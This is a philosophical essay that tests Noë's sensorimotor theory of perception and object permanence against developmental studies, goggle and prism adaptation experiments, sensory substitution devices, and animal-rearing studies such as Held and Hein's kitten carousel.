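In 2001, O'Regan and Noë didn't count things wholly out of sight as seen. Noë has since extended his idea that presence is access to cover such things, and says presence is "always a matter of degree". Fingerhut, in *The Body and the Experience of Presence*, describes the resulting scale. The back of the tomato in front of you is strongly present. A tomato in the next room is less present, but you know how to get there. Noë knows how to get in touch with his friend Dominic in another country, for instance by phone, so Dominic is present too, though only weakly.

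The scale fits well with how we experience objects going out of sight. When the last sliver of the ball passes behind the sofa, your sense of the ball doesn't suddenly end. Noë can say that your access to it became slightly less direct. He can also treat thinking about an absent thing as continuous with seeing it, since he holds that perception and thought "differ as sight and touch differ".

Kristjan Laasik objects that Noë's discussions conflate two kinds of presence, which he calls presence as absence and virtual presence. Roughly, a thing has presence as absence if you experience it as something you are not now seeing, like the far side of the tomato. It has virtual presence if being able to get at it substitutes for having it in view, as with detail in a scene that you could look at but haven't. Laasik argues that it is implausible on either understanding that Dominic and the tomato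 differ only in degree. This seems right, because the far side of the tomato is a hidden part of something you are looking at, while Dominic is not part of anything visible in the room. Nor will looking harder at the room reveal more of him, as it would reveal more detail.

Noë doesn't want to say that we perceive everything on Earth, so he adds conditions. We are perceptually conscious of a thing only if what we sense changes when we move and also when the thing itself changes. O'Regan calls the first feature bodiliness and the second grabbiness, because a sudden change in a thing we can see tends to grab our attention. Fingerhut thinks that the conditions contradict other passages in which Noë lets presence extend much further. They also can't explain why the ball behind the sofa seems so much nearer to being seen than Dominic does, since both fail the two tests. If you shift your head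 slightly, you sense no change in the ball, and if it turned from red to blue you wouldn't notice.

A hidden thing's presence may depend on how easily you could bring it into view. But in *What could have been done (but wasn't)*, Declerck points out that the action that would reveal it is only a possibility, and Noë has to explain how an action that nobody performs can make something present now. The difficulty grows with distance, because some possible action would bring almost anything into view. Fingerhut describes a case in which presence changes although nobody moves. If I tell you that Aristotle is at the door and about to knock, he becomes more vivid to you because you have new information. Fingerhut concludes that news can affect presence directly, alongside bodily skill.

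Even a satisfactory scale of presence would leave most of object permanence unexplained. A spider that you saw run under the bed may be vividly present to you although you have no idea where it is now. You may also know exactly where your passport is and have no sense of its presence at all. Real access can't explain tracking either, for the same reason that it couldn't explain why a façade looks solid. If the ball has dropped through a trapdoor behind the screen, you still expect it to roll out.

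### Piaget and Spelke

Developmental psychologists have also debated whether a grasp of hidden objects comes from acting, and their arguments don't rely on how things seem to adults. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants build object permanence gradually through action, over roughly the first two years. He held that a baby at first doesn't separate a thing from what the baby does with it, so a toy under a cloth no longer exists for the baby. Later the baby lifts the cloth to get the toy, but if you then hide the toy under a second cloth while the baby watches, the baby may search under the first one, where the action worked before. Only near the end of the two years can the child work out where a toy has gone when you move it while it is hidden.

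Piaget explained what the child gains using Henri Poincaré's idea that movements through space form a group, so that you can combine any two into a third and undo any of them. A child who has mastered this in practice can go behind the sofa and come back, or reach the same spot by a different route, and can therefore treat a hidden ball as having a place in space. This is close to reversible occlusion, understood as something an infant has to achieve. Piaget thought that action leads the child to a mental representation of objects that no longer depends on acting, so that action is a cause of the ability but not part of it, whereas Noë thinks that the practical knowledge remains part of perceiving.

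Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, holds that infants have a basic notion of an object early on and don't need to reach or crawl to acquire it. She and Katherine Kinzler count it as core knowledge, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a set of specialised systems that work early in development and support later learning. In this limited notion, objects hold together as they move, travel along continuous paths, and affect each other only by touching. *Perceptual completion of surfaces in infancy*, a paper from the 1980s that draws on Spelke's experiments, reports that infants pick out objects by how surfaces are arranged and how they move, but not by colour, texture, aligned edges or symmetry, all of which adults use.

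You need the rule about continuous paths for the ball behind the screen, since it implies that a ball seen on the left and then on the right must have passed through the places in between. The rule does not describe how the view changes when you walk. If Spelke is right, an infant who did not understand how walking changes the view could still expect the ball to come out, and the infant's knowledge would cover the items on the list that sensorimotor knowledge supplies least well.

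Much of the disagreement is about which behaviour shows that an infant has object permanence. Piaget relied on searching, but a baby who knows where a toy is may still fail to plan a reach for it. Spelke's side relies largely on looking, since infants of a few months look longer when a hidden object seems to behave impossibly. But a longer look may show only that something interrupted the path the baby's eyes were following. An early ability may also be learned. At one eye movement a second for eight waking hours a day, a baby of three and a half months has already moved its eyes about three million times and watched many things pass behind others.

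### What each version predicts

The four versions of the movement requirement make different predictions about who can keep track of a ball behind a screen.

| Claim | Infants | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement-now | An infant loses track of the ball whenever its eyes and body are still | An animal trained to hold its gaze loses track of the ball | A system with a fixed camera can't keep track of the ball |
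| Movement-history | Infants who haven't yet moved themselves in the relevant way don't expect the ball to come out | Animals that others have always moved about never come to expect it | A system that learns only from recorded video fails, however much video it gets |
| Know-how | Any infant who tracks the ball also anticipates how its own movements change the view | The same holds for any animal, even one that can do both at birth | Any system that tracks the ball can also predict what moving the camera would reveal |
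| Varied-views | Infants whom adults carry about do as well as infants who crawl | Animals that others move about do well, and animals kept to one fixed view fail | Video from moving cameras is enough, and video from one fixed camera is not |

The claim that you must be moving at that moment to perceive the object is the least plausible of these, and Noë doesn't hold it. You can keep still, stare at the edge of the screen and wait for the ball without forgetting about it.

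To test the movement-history claim, a researcher has to say in advance which movements count. If only crawling and reaching count, experiments on infants too young to do either can refute the claim. If eye movements are enough, every sighted infant has the required history, and no experiment on infants can refute it. Machines allow a cleaner test, because a system can learn from video without having controlled a camera. But a machine counts against the claim only if it learned to track hidden objects, rather than being programmed to assume that objects persist.

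The know-how claim predicts that two abilities go together, but not when they appear. An infant, animal or machine that reliably tracked hidden objects without knowing how its own movement would change the view would count against it. One that had this knowledge but couldn't track hidden objects would not, because the claim makes the knowledge necessary, not sufficient. Noë could answer that the infant, animal or machine in the first case tracks objects without perceiving them. That would protect his theory of perception, but he could no longer hope that it also explains object permanence.

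The varied-views claim may be true of solid shape but false of permanence. A fixed camera above a busy street records thousands of cars passing behind buses and reappearing. A learner that watched only that street might learn to track hidden cars but still have a poor grasp of what the far side of a parked car looks like. If a newborn animal tracked a hidden object before it had seen anything go out of sight, that would count against both the varied-views claim and the movement-history claim. The know-how claim could survive, because evolution might have supplied the sensorimotor knowledge too.

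## Experiments on adults who control or only receive what they see

Psychologists have investigated what introspection can't reveal by altering or removing the link between moving and seeing in adults. They have also compared active observers, whose own movements change what they sense, with passive observers, who get the same kind of input without controlling it. Every participant in these experiments had been moving around since infancy, so the results can't show whether someone who had never moved would see objects. They are relevant to the movement-now claim, to what sensorimotor knowledge contributes to seeing, and to whether people must move themselves to learn a new link between movement and vision.

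### Living with an inverted image

In the 1890s the American psychologist George Stratton covered his left eye and wore over his right eye a lens system that rotated his retinal image by 180 degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wore it for 21.5 hours over three days, and in a second experiment for 81.5 hours over eight days. At first he reached for things in the wrong direction, and the scene swung about when he turned his head. By the end he could do many things fluently, and the world often looked "right side up" to him.

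The swinging follows from the optics. If you turn your head 10 degrees to the right, a stationary scene slides 10 degrees to the left relative to your head, and you see it as still. Through Stratton's lenses, the same turn made the scene slide 10 degrees to the right. If your brain expects a slide of 10 degrees to the left, you will see the scene move 20 degrees to the right. Turning only your eyes has no such effect because the lenses stay fixed to your head, so the image shifts across the retina just as it would if you looked around a scene that really was upside down. Inverting lenses therefore change the sensorimotor contingencies of the head, hands and body, but leave those of the eyes largely unchanged.

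Theodor Erismann and his student Ivo Kohler ran much longer experiments at the University of Innsbruck, many of them with a mirror that swapped only top and bottom. Sachse, Beermann and colleagues (2017), in *The world is upside down*, describe three typical phases. For the first three days, participants saw everything upside down and made many mistakes. By about the fifth day, an object that looked upside down could suddenly look upright when they traced its shape with their hands. From the sixth day, they constantly saw the world upright and behaved normally. When they took the glasses off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes. Kohler wore reversing spectacles day and night for 124 days, and other participants cycled and went on ski tours in theirs.

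The evidence for upright vision in these experiments comes mostly from participants' own descriptions. Neurophysiologists in Frankfurt later repeated the experiments with four young men, who wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days, and added tests that did not depend on such descriptions. One test used shaded discs. A disc that is lighter at the top usually looks like a bump, and one that is lighter at the bottom looks like a hollow, because the visual system treats light as coming from above. Inverting glasses reverse this, so a man's answers should have returned to normal if his vision had turned upright. Three of the men went on seeing bumps as hollows until the end, and the fourth gave mixed answers from the fifth day. All four still read ordinary print more slowly than upside-down print, which their glasses turned the right way up. Brain scans showed no change in how the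 early visual areas map the visual field. By then the men could ride bicycles and find their way through a crowded department store, but none said that the world looked upright.

These results conflict with the Innsbruck reports, in which lasting upright vision began on day six. The two would agree if "upright" meant that participants had stopped noticing the inversion and could handle what they saw without effort. But this does not explain why the Innsbruck participants saw the world upside down after removing their glasses and the Frankfurt men did not. Skilled movement clearly returns within days. It is much less certain that the scene ever comes to look upright, and tests that don't rely on participants' descriptions suggest that it usually does not.

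### Does disrupting the link cause blindness?

Noë uses these experiments to argue for experiential blindness, which involves no damage to the eyes or brain. A person has it if they receive normal visual stimulation but can't connect it with movement and thought, so it doesn't show them how things are. He also cites people who have just had cataracts removed, but he accepts a critic's reply that years of blindness may have left their visual sensations abnormal. Distorting glasses avoid this problem because the light reaching the eye is sharp and full of information and the wearer's visual system is healthy.

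On Noë's account, someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right at first partly loses the ability to see, because their sensorimotor knowledge no longer fits. They do not yet see left-hand things on the right. As they adapt, things on the left begin to look as if they are on the right, but still feel and sound as if they are on the left. Next, those things also feel and sound as if they are on the right. If the wearer keeps exploring actively, things on the left finally look as if they are on the left. Taking the glasses off disrupts vision again, although the eyes receive the same input as before the experiment.

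Noë relies mainly on the reports of K, one of Kohler's subjects, who described walls that slanted, a truck that bent and a road that arched "like a wave". Noë admits that K was not completely blind, since K recognised trucks and trees. He explains that goggles disturb only spatial contingencies, so the wearer still sees colours and can tell whether the lights are on.

K's trouble is better described as distorted vision than as blindness. He wore prisms of 15 and 20 degrees, which bend the scene, rather than glasses that swap left and right. He still saw a great deal, including a truck that seemed to bend and a road that seemed to arch. The Innsbruck reports also do not support the order of Noë's stages. During the first three days, participants held cups upside down to be filled and stepped over street signs that were actually above them. They saw definite things in the wrong places from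 the start, with no earlier stage of failing to see.

K complained of what happened with "every movement of my head". Someone who kept their head still behind inverting lenses could look around with their eyes without meeting any unfamiliar sensorimotor contingencies, so the theory implies that they should see an upside-down room perfectly well. The glasses mainly disturb where things seem to be and whether they seem to stay still. No participant is reported to have lost the sense that a cup is a single solid thing. These experiments therefore give little support to the claim that seeing whole objects depends on sensorimotor know-how.

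Goggles that scramble the visual input completely, so that wearers begin with meaningless noise, might provide a better test. Blackmore (2001) proposes this in *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*. She thinks the theory predicts that wearers would learn to see again by exploring, and would find this no harder than adapting to inversion. The second prediction seems too strong, because scrambling, unlike inversion, separates neighbouring points, so the wearer would have far more to learn. But if people did learn to see through such goggles, it would be striking evidence that vision can be built from sensorimotor contingencies.

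### Moving your arm or having it moved

Prisms that shift the whole scene to one side are easier to study than inverting lenses, because people adapt to them in minutes. Helmholtz found that people reaching for things through such prisms first miss in the direction of the shift, then gradually become accurate. When they take the prisms off, they miss in the opposite direction. Experimenters can use this aftereffect to measure adaptation without relying on what people say they see.

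In the late 1950s and 1960s, Richard Held and his colleagues tested whether people have to move themselves to adapt to prisms. In one experiment, people watched their own hand through prisms while swinging it back and forth in time with a metronome. In the passive condition, the experimenter swung the person's hand at the same rate, so the person saw much the same thing. Only the people who moved their own hands adapted. In experiments on whole-body movement, people who walked about wearing prisms adapted, while people who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. But people who propelled the wheelchair themselves didn't adapt either, although they controlled their own movement. Held concluded that the practice had to match the skill he was testing.

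Other experimenters found that passive people can adapt if they have a clear sign that something is wrong. In one experiment, 16 people had an arm strapped into a motor-driven cradle. Each person said when they thought their hidden finger was pointing at a target, then saw how far off it was. When they later pointed by themselves, their aim had shifted by an average of 3.6 degrees, about a third of the displacement. In another, 20 people kept still with their heads clamped and looked through mirrors that shifted the view sideways by two inches. A lighted rod moved towards each person's face and touched their lips, though it looked as if it would pass to the left of the mouth. After 20 touches, their pointing had shifted by 0.64 inches, again about a third. When the rod stopped just short of the face, their pointing hardly changed. The active people in Held's hand experiments also corrected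 for only about a third of the displacement, although the procedures differed, so the comparison is only rough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several more experiments in which people adapted while someone else moved them, while their limbs moved involuntarily, or while they kept still. Other researchers repeated the wheelchair experiment and found as much adaptation in people who were pushed as in people who walked. Held then weakened his claim to say that people who don't move themselves had not been shown to compensate fully.

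The psychologist Robert Welch and others explain both sets of results by whether the person has enough information to detect the mismatch between what they see and where things are. You know the position of a limb much more accurately while you are moving it than when it is still or someone else is moving it, so active movement makes the mismatch obvious. Irvin Rock described a second source of information. As you walk towards an object, it stays in the same direction while everything to either side drifts outwards. If prisms shift your view 15 degrees to the left, the object you are approaching stays 15 degrees to the left instead of straight ahead. A passenger in a wheelchair could notice this too, if they could tell which way the chair was facing.

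If the information explanation is right, self-movement helps people relearn but isn't necessary. This counts against Noë's remark that only self-movement lets a perceiver test and learn the patterns. It doesn't count against the know-how claim, since someone hit on the lips by a rod may have learned, without moving, something about how movement and vision fit together. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, still says that people need feedback from their own actions to adapt.

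### Does vision change, or the felt position of the body?

When people stop missing the target, they may be seeing it in a new place, or they may be feeling their arm in a new place. Stratton came to favour the second explanation after spending three days looking into mirrors that showed his body from above. He concluded that we come to feel things wherever we constantly see them, and that if we always saw our bodies a hundred yards away, we would probably feel them there. Charles Harris later developed this into the view that adaptation changes how the brain interprets signals from the muscles and joints. The signals from a reaching arm stay the same, but the brain takes them to mean that the arm has followed a different path. If the brain reinterprets signals from the neck, the person may feel that their head is slightly turned when it is straight. That would also explain why Helmholtz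 found that practice with one hand improved his aim with the other.

Susan Hurley and Noë object that this view makes people wrong about their own experience. Someone who had adapted to reversed vision would still see and feel things on the right as if they were on the left, but it would seem to them that they saw and felt those things on the right. Harris had already offered a simpler description. People who learn to read mirror writing become fluent, but the letters still look reversed to them. Adapted wearers may similarly get used to how things look, so the world could seem normal again without their being wrong about their experience. When Stratton took off his lenses after eight days, he found the scene bewildering but had "hardly the feeling" that it was upside down, which fits Harris's view.

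Adaptation to curved lines is better evidence of a change in vision itself, because a new sense of where your arm is wouldn't make a bent line look straighter. Some prisms make straight edges look curved. Held and Joseph Rekosh had people wear them in a room covered with random spots, so there were no edges to compare. People who walked around adapted to the curvature, and people who rode on a cart did not. This was some of Held's best evidence, since neither group could detect the distortion from the spots. But when Gyr, Willey and Henry (1979) repeated part of the experiment in *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space*, they found no effect with the original prism orientation or with one that should have worked better. They suggested that differences in attention might matter, and that the evidence for sensorimotor processes in perception might need re-examining.

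*Impact of Oculomotor Retraining on the Visual Perception of Curvature* reports an experiment by Herbert Pick and John Hay, in which eight people wore prisms for 42 days and adapted by an average of 30% to the curvature the prisms produced. Some of this adaptation may not involve movement, because Gibson found in 1933 that staring at a curved line for a few minutes makes it look straighter. That effect is too small to account for all of the 30%. Vision therefore adapts slowly and incompletely, and the replication leaves it doubtful that this adaptation requires people to move themselves.

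### Seeing with the skin

In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that turned the image from a video camera into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's back. A later version used weak electrical pulses on the tongue. At first people felt only tickling on the skin. After training, many stopped noticing the vibrations and said they perceived objects in front of them. They learned to judge shape, size and position, and some could bat a rolling ball.

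Bach-y-Rita reported that this happened only when users controlled the camera. People who received the vibrations while someone else moved the camera, or while it stayed still, felt only patterns on their skin. Hurley and Noë explain that users must learn new sensorimotor contingencies. When a user turns the camera left, the pattern moves right across the skin, as an image moves across the retina when the eye turns. This doesn't happen in ordinary touch. On their view, the experience becomes more like seeing because the contingencies resemble those of vision, even though the signals still arrive through the skin.

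The rival explanation is that passive users can't work out what the vibrations mean. If the pattern slides to the right, an object may have moved to the right or the camera may have turned to the left. Users can tell which happened only if they know how the camera is moving, as they do when they steer it. In the early experiments, the users who knew how the camera moved were the ones who controlled it, so those experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. Someone could separate them by moving the camera for users while letting them follow exactly where it was pointing, for example by resting a hand on it. If these users came to perceive objects in front of them, steering would have mattered only because it let users know how the camera was moving.

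In a well-known incident, an experimenter zoomed the camera in without warning, and a trained user lurched backwards as if something were rushing towards him, even though the vibrations were on his back. He took the change to be happening in front of him, although he had not caused it. This suggests that users need to steer the camera only while learning to use the device, if at all.

Noticing that your movements change a signal isn't enough to make you perceive an object. In 2005 Malika Auvray, O'Regan and two colleagues fitted 60 people with a head-mounted camera that turned images into sound, without telling them what it did. Participants generally noticed that their movements affected the sound, but fewer inferred that it came from an object in the space around them. They had at least the beginnings of sensorimotor knowledge, yet often did not make that inference. Such knowledge may still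 be necessary for perceiving objects with the device.

### Walking round an object and watching it turn

In the most direct tests of the movement requirement, active and passive observers get the same views of the same solid object. If only the views matter, both groups should see the same thing.

In 2001 Mark Wexler and three colleagues reported in *Nature* that people who move their heads and people who keep still can see different surfaces in identical images. They showed people surfaces made of dots on a screen, which a computer updated as the viewer moved their head, so that the surface seemed to stay in one place. They then played recordings of these images to people who kept still.

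A simplified calculation shows why head movement can make a difference. Suppose a surface turns slowly in front of one eye, at a rate ω. A dot at depth z behind the pivot crosses the image at a speed of roughly ωz. Reversing the signs of both ω and z leaves the speed unchanged. So a surface that slants away to the right and turns one way produces almost the same motion as one that slants away to the left and turns the other way, and a still viewer who has only the motion to go on can't tell them apart.

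A viewer who moves can tell a slanted surface from its mirror image. If you move your head 5 cm sideways while looking at something 50 cm away, you go about 6 degrees round it, and a stationary object turns by that amount in the opposite direction relative to you. This fixes the sign of ω, and so the slant. To produce the same image, the mirror-image surface would have to turn about 11 degrees in the room, following you as you moved. In further experiments, Wexler and his colleagues found that moving viewers prefer the interpretation in which the object stays still in the room, even when another interpretation would keep its shape more rigid.

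This is good evidence that the visual system uses information about the viewer's own movement to work out an object's shape. In later experiments, Wexler found that the viewer's motor command matters, since people who moved their heads voluntarily could see different surfaces from people whom someone else moved along the same path. These results fit the know-how claim better than any from the goggles experiments. But the displays offered few other clues, whereas most objects also have shading, texture and outlines, and you see them with two eyes. Other assumptions can also override the preference for a stationary object. The inside of a hollow mask usually looks like an ordinary face, and as you walk past, it seems to turn and follow you.

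Controlling an object also helps people to remember it. Karin Harman, Keith Humphrey and Melvyn Goodale (1999) let people turn unfamiliar virtual objects on a screen with a trackball, and showed other people a recording of the same views. The people who had turned the objects themselves later recognised them faster. Because both groups saw the same views, the difference must come from control, but not necessarily from sensorimotor knowledge. It may come from being able to choose when to move on to the next view, which the passive viewers couldn't do. The passive viewers also learned to recognise the objects, so control made learning more efficient but wasn't necessary for it.

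In experiments published in 1998 and 1999, Daniel Simons and Ranxiao Frances Wang compared walking round a scene with having the scene turn. People looked at five objects on a round table and then, after a short interval with the table out of sight, said which object had moved. Between the two views, either the person walked to a new position or the table turned to give the same change in view. People did better when they had walked. They did worse with the turning table even when they could watch it turn or turned it themselves, so control over the change in view didn't by itself produce the advantage of walking. In 2002, Simons, Wang and a colleague found the same advantage for recognising single objects.

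A natural interpretation is that people use sensorimotor knowledge to keep track of where things are relative to themselves as they walk. Weimin Mou, Hui Zhang and Timothy McNamara offered a narrower one in 2009. They repeated the experiment and again found that walking helped, but the advantage disappeared when a marker on the table showed people, at the second view, the direction from which they had first looked. Walking seems to help because it lets people work out how the new view relates to the old one, which the marker also does. As with the prisms, self-movement is an unusually good source of a particular piece of information, and passive people do about as well once they get that information in another way.

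In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki, Anil Seth and two colleagues tested whether an object's response to a person's actions affects how soon the person becomes aware of it. They used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye hide an image shown to the other for some seconds. The hidden image was an unfamiliar virtual object that either responded live to the participant's hand movements or replayed earlier movements. People became aware of the live objects sooner, and a second experiment with freer hand movements gave the same result.

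The experiment also included live objects that turned in the opposite direction to normal. These reached awareness as quickly as the ones that turned the right way. This result fits poorly with a theory on which perceivers draw on contingencies they have already mastered, because a reversed object breaks the familiar rule. It helped that the object's movement depended on the person's, whichever way the object turned. The reason may just be that people attend more to something that responds to them. The experiment also measured how soon people noticed the objects, not whether they looked solid, so it shows that action affects awareness but doesn't show that action makes people see whole objects.

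### A ball with no back

If seeing an object as solid depended on what you know you would find by moving, learning that it was hollow should make it look hollow. Vebjørn Ekroll and three colleagues tested this in 2016 with a magician's prop, a half-shell that looks like a complete ball from the front. Participants put a fingertip inside the shell and could feel that it had no back, but they still saw a complete ball. Their finger also felt shorter, as if it had shrunk to make room for the missing half of the ball.

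People therefore still sense a back even when they know there isn't one and have touched the place where it should be. This conflicts with Kim's description of an apple that stops looking solid once you discover it is only a depiction, though a flat picture and a half-shell may differ in this respect. Ekroll and his colleagues conclude that the visual system itself represents the back, and that people are neither guessing nor imagining it. Noë can reply that sensorimotor knowledge is implicit, so a lifetime of seeing round things from all sides might outweigh a minute's experience of a trick. But the explanation would then rest on a fixed expectation that does not change with what the person can now find out by moving their finger. Such an expectation could equally be an assumption about shapes that doesn't involve movement, for instance that a surface curving away at its edges belongs to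 a closed, rounded thing.

### Images held still on the retina

The best evidence for the movement-now claim comes from experiments that cancel the effect of eye movements. In the early 1950s, Robert Ditchburn's group in Britain and Lorrin Riggs's group in the United States used optical systems attached to a contact lens, so that the image moved with the eye and stayed on the same receptors. Within seconds the image faded. You normally can't see the blood vessels in front of your retina because their shadows also always fall on the same places.

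Very little movement is enough to prevent fading. Even when you stare at a point, your eyes drift and make tiny jumps, most of them much smaller than a degree. A shift of a twelfth of a degree moves the image across several receptors in the centre of the retina, and corresponds to about 0.7 mm on the surface of a tomato 50 cm away. The pupil is roughly 1 cm in front of the point the eye turns around, so it moves sideways by only about 0.015 mm, which would reveal about five millionths of the tomato's surface. The movements that keep the tomato visible are therefore far too small to show you its sides, and can't be how you come to see it as a whole.

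The viewer does not have to make the movement. An image held still on the retina fades, but it comes back if it flickers or if the experimenter shifts it. An optician who moves a small light beside your eye can make you see the shadows of your blood vessels as a branching tree, because the shadows fall on new receptors. Noë infers that paralysis of the eyes would cause blindness, but this would follow only if nothing else moved the image. In ordinary life the head sways, breathing moves the body, and things in view move.

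Blackmore points out that most people conclude from fading only that vision needs changing input, whereas O'Regan and Noë say that the perceiver must actively produce the changes. She suggests testing this on pairs of people. One person would look around a scene normally, and the other would receive exactly the same changing images, which their own eye movements would not affect. She thinks O'Regan and Noë must predict that the second person would be blind. That prediction follows from the movement-now claim if the perceiver has to control the movement, but not from the know-how claim, because the second person would still have a lifetime's knowledge of how eye movements change what they see, although the images would keep contradicting it. If the second person saw the scene, even if it seemed to jump about, the movement-now claim would be false in the version that requires the perceiver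 to control the movement.

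## Animals raised with restricted movement or vision

Adults have already spent a lifetime moving about, and experimenters can't undo that. With a newborn animal, they can control what it sees from its first exposure to light and whether its movements change what it sees.

### The kitten carousel

Richard Held, who ran the prism experiments on active and passive adults, published the best-known study of this kind with Alan Hein in 1963. They used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in darkness until one kitten in each was strong enough to pull the apparatus, at eight to twelve weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in the light, inside a cylinder with vertical stripes on its wall. The active kitten walked in a harness at one end of a pivoting bar, and the passive kitten rode in a small gondola at the other end. Chains and pulleys passed the active kitten's movements on to the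 gondola, so when the active kitten turned or moved towards the wall, the passive one did too. The stripes looked the same all the way round, so the two kittens saw much the same things.

From two to ten weeks old, the other two pairs spent three hours a day in the lit laboratory, in holders that stopped them from walking. They had therefore spent nearly 170 hours seeing without walking before they entered the carousel.

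Held and Hein gave the kittens three tests. In the first, the experimenter held a kitten and lowered it towards the edge of a table to see whether it stretched out its forepaws before reaching the edge, as a normal kitten does. In the second, the experimenter moved a hand quickly towards the kitten's face to see whether it blinked. The third was the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a bridge across the middle. A patterned surface lies just below the glass on one side of the bridge and far below it on the other. A kitten that responds to depth steps off the bridge on the shallow side.

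After an average of about 30 hours in the carousel, spread over ten days, the active kittens stretched out their paws and blinked in the tests, while the passive kittens did neither. On the cliff, every active kitten chose the shallow side in all 12 of its trials, which a kitten choosing at random would do about once in 4,000 attempts. The passive kittens chose more or less at random, even those with the 170 extra hours of light. But after two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally on the tests.

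Noë attributes the difference between the active and passive kittens to self-movement, but he admits in a note that the passive kitten wasn't blind and probably knew a good deal about the effects of moving its eyes and head. The experiment therefore compares kittens with more and less sensorimotor knowledge, and can't show what a kitten with none would see.

The passive kittens saw the changing views without walking, so their failure favours the movement-history claim over the varied-views claim. But this holds only for depth, since none of the tests measured whether a kitten saw an object as solid or kept track of a hidden one. Some readers have drawn much broader conclusions. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, quote *The Embodied Mind*, the 1991 book that introduced many philosophers to the kittens, as saying the study supports the view that we see objects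 through "the visual guidance of action". Held and Hein's results don't support that conclusion about objects.

### Did the passive kittens see the drop?

Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, argues that a passive kitten might have seen the drop perfectly well but not known how to respond, because it had too little experience of walking on edges to know what an edge meant for its body. As far as the data show, he says, both kittens may have had exactly the same visual experiences. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* similarly warns against drawing strong conclusions about experience from an animal's behavior.

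Prinz is right that the tests can't settle what the kittens experienced, but his explanation needs some revision. The floor of the carousel was flat, so the active kittens hadn't practised on edges in the light either. They had learned how the view changed as they walked, and this was enough to avoid a drop they had never encountered. The blinking test is also hard for Prinz to explain, because blinking at a hand takes no skill in walking. He could reply that kittens learn to blink by bumping into things, which the passive kittens had little chance to do while they could see.

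Another objection is that riding in the gondola damaged an ability the kittens already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from Leo Ganz that passive transport may have disrupted an innate tendency to stretch out the paws towards a visible surface. If so, the experiment shows that abnormal rearing can disrupt a reflex, but provides little evidence about how depth perception normally develops.

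Hein, Held and a colleague reported follow-up experiments in 1970 that bear on both objections. In one, each kitten saw through one eye while it walked and through the other while the apparatus carried it. When it later used the eye it had walked with, it stretched out its paws and avoided the deep side of the cliff, but with the other eye it failed both tests. So its legs worked, and it wasn't simply afraid to move or ignorant of what edges are. It lacked a connection between the other eye and its behaviour. Prinz could accept this, because he thinks the passive kittens failed to link what they saw to commands to their muscles, and such links might form separately for each eye.

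In another of the experiments, kittens that rode passively before taking the active role needed more hours of walking to learn to stretch out a paw than kittens that had always walked. This suggests that passive riding did some harm. A kitten in the gondola could move its legs, but this didn't affect how the world moved past, so it may have learned to ignore its leg movements. Noë could say that it had acquired the wrong sensorimotor knowledge. If so, the passive kittens don't show how an animal would do if it simply hadn't moved, because they had spent hours learning that moving their legs made no difference to what they saw.

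These kittens also learned some skills without others. A kitten that can't see its own paws while it grows up learns to walk by sight and to stretch out its forelegs towards a surface, but it can't place a paw accurately. According to Hein, visually guided reaching can't develop until the kitten can guide its walking by sight. So a kitten that reaches badly may still be able to see where things are.

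### Kittens with something to watch

Held's own laboratory obtained the same pattern in 1970, so Prinz overstates the case when he adds that nobody ever replicated the original study. Bermejo and colleagues do say, however, that others found it particularly difficult to replicate. Richard Walk, who had devised the visual cliff with Eleanor Gibson, and two colleagues made the most informative later attempt. In 1988 they suggested that passive kittens do badly because they pay less attention to their surroundings, since a kitten riding in a gondola doesn't have to look where it is going, as a walking kitten does, and may be half asleep.

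In one experiment, some kittens were raised in a stationary cart facing a track on which toy cars raced. Others could drive a motorised cart by lifting their heads, which closed a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side of a visual cliff from the shallow side. Kittens that got similar amounts of light but had nothing to hold their attention did not.

The kittens with the toy cars stayed in one place while other things moved. They had neither walked nor ridden through a changing scene, yet they still responded to depth. This is good evidence against any version of the movement-history claim on which an animal must walk to perceive depth. It also means that if an animal needs varied views to perceive depth, moving objects can provide enough of them. The result from the kittens that drove themselves is more limited, because they still controlled where they went, but it shows that control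 over one's path can be enough without walking.

A defender of Noë can point out that the kittens watching the cars moved their heads a great deal. If a kitten shifts its head 2 cm to one side, a toy car 20 cm away moves by almost 6 degrees in its view, while a wall a metre away moves by about 1 degree. Even small head movements therefore give a kitten plenty of information about depth and a chance to learn how its movements change what it sees. Bermejo and colleagues make this point, and add that the kittens' attention would probably have faded if they hadn't been able to look around. They conclude that the experiment can't separate attention from movement of the eyes and head.

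So the movement-history claim survives if eye and head movements count. Hein pursued this possibility in kittens with one surgically immobilised eye. He hypothesised that eye movements provide an innate link between vision and movement, on which kittens build their other skills. In 1979 he and three colleagues reported in *Science* that kittens did not learn to guide their behaviour by an eye that couldn't move. This is better evidence for the movement-history claim than the carousel, but it has the same main weakness, because the researchers measured what the kittens did, which leaves open what they saw. Immobilising an eye also changes the images that reach it, as well as removing some of the kitten's control over them.

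Bermejo and colleagues would go further and count attention as activity. By that definition, every kitten that learned anything was active, including one that kept still and watched. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it means giving up the idea that perceiving depends on knowing what happens when you move.

### Mice in a virtual tunnel

Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller (2017) made a cleaner comparison in *Cell*, using mice. The mice grew up in the dark except for sessions in a virtual tunnel, where they ran on a ball with their heads fixed in place. For one group, the walls moved past at a speed that matched the mice's running. For the other, the walls moved independently of it. Both groups could run and saw the walls go by, but only the first could learn that running made the walls move.

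Attinger, Wang and Keller then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. While a mouse ran through a tunnel whose walls moved in response to its running, they briefly stopped the walls. Some neurons in mice from the coupled group responded strongly to this mismatch between an animal's running and what it saw, but the response was much weaker in mice from the uncoupled group.

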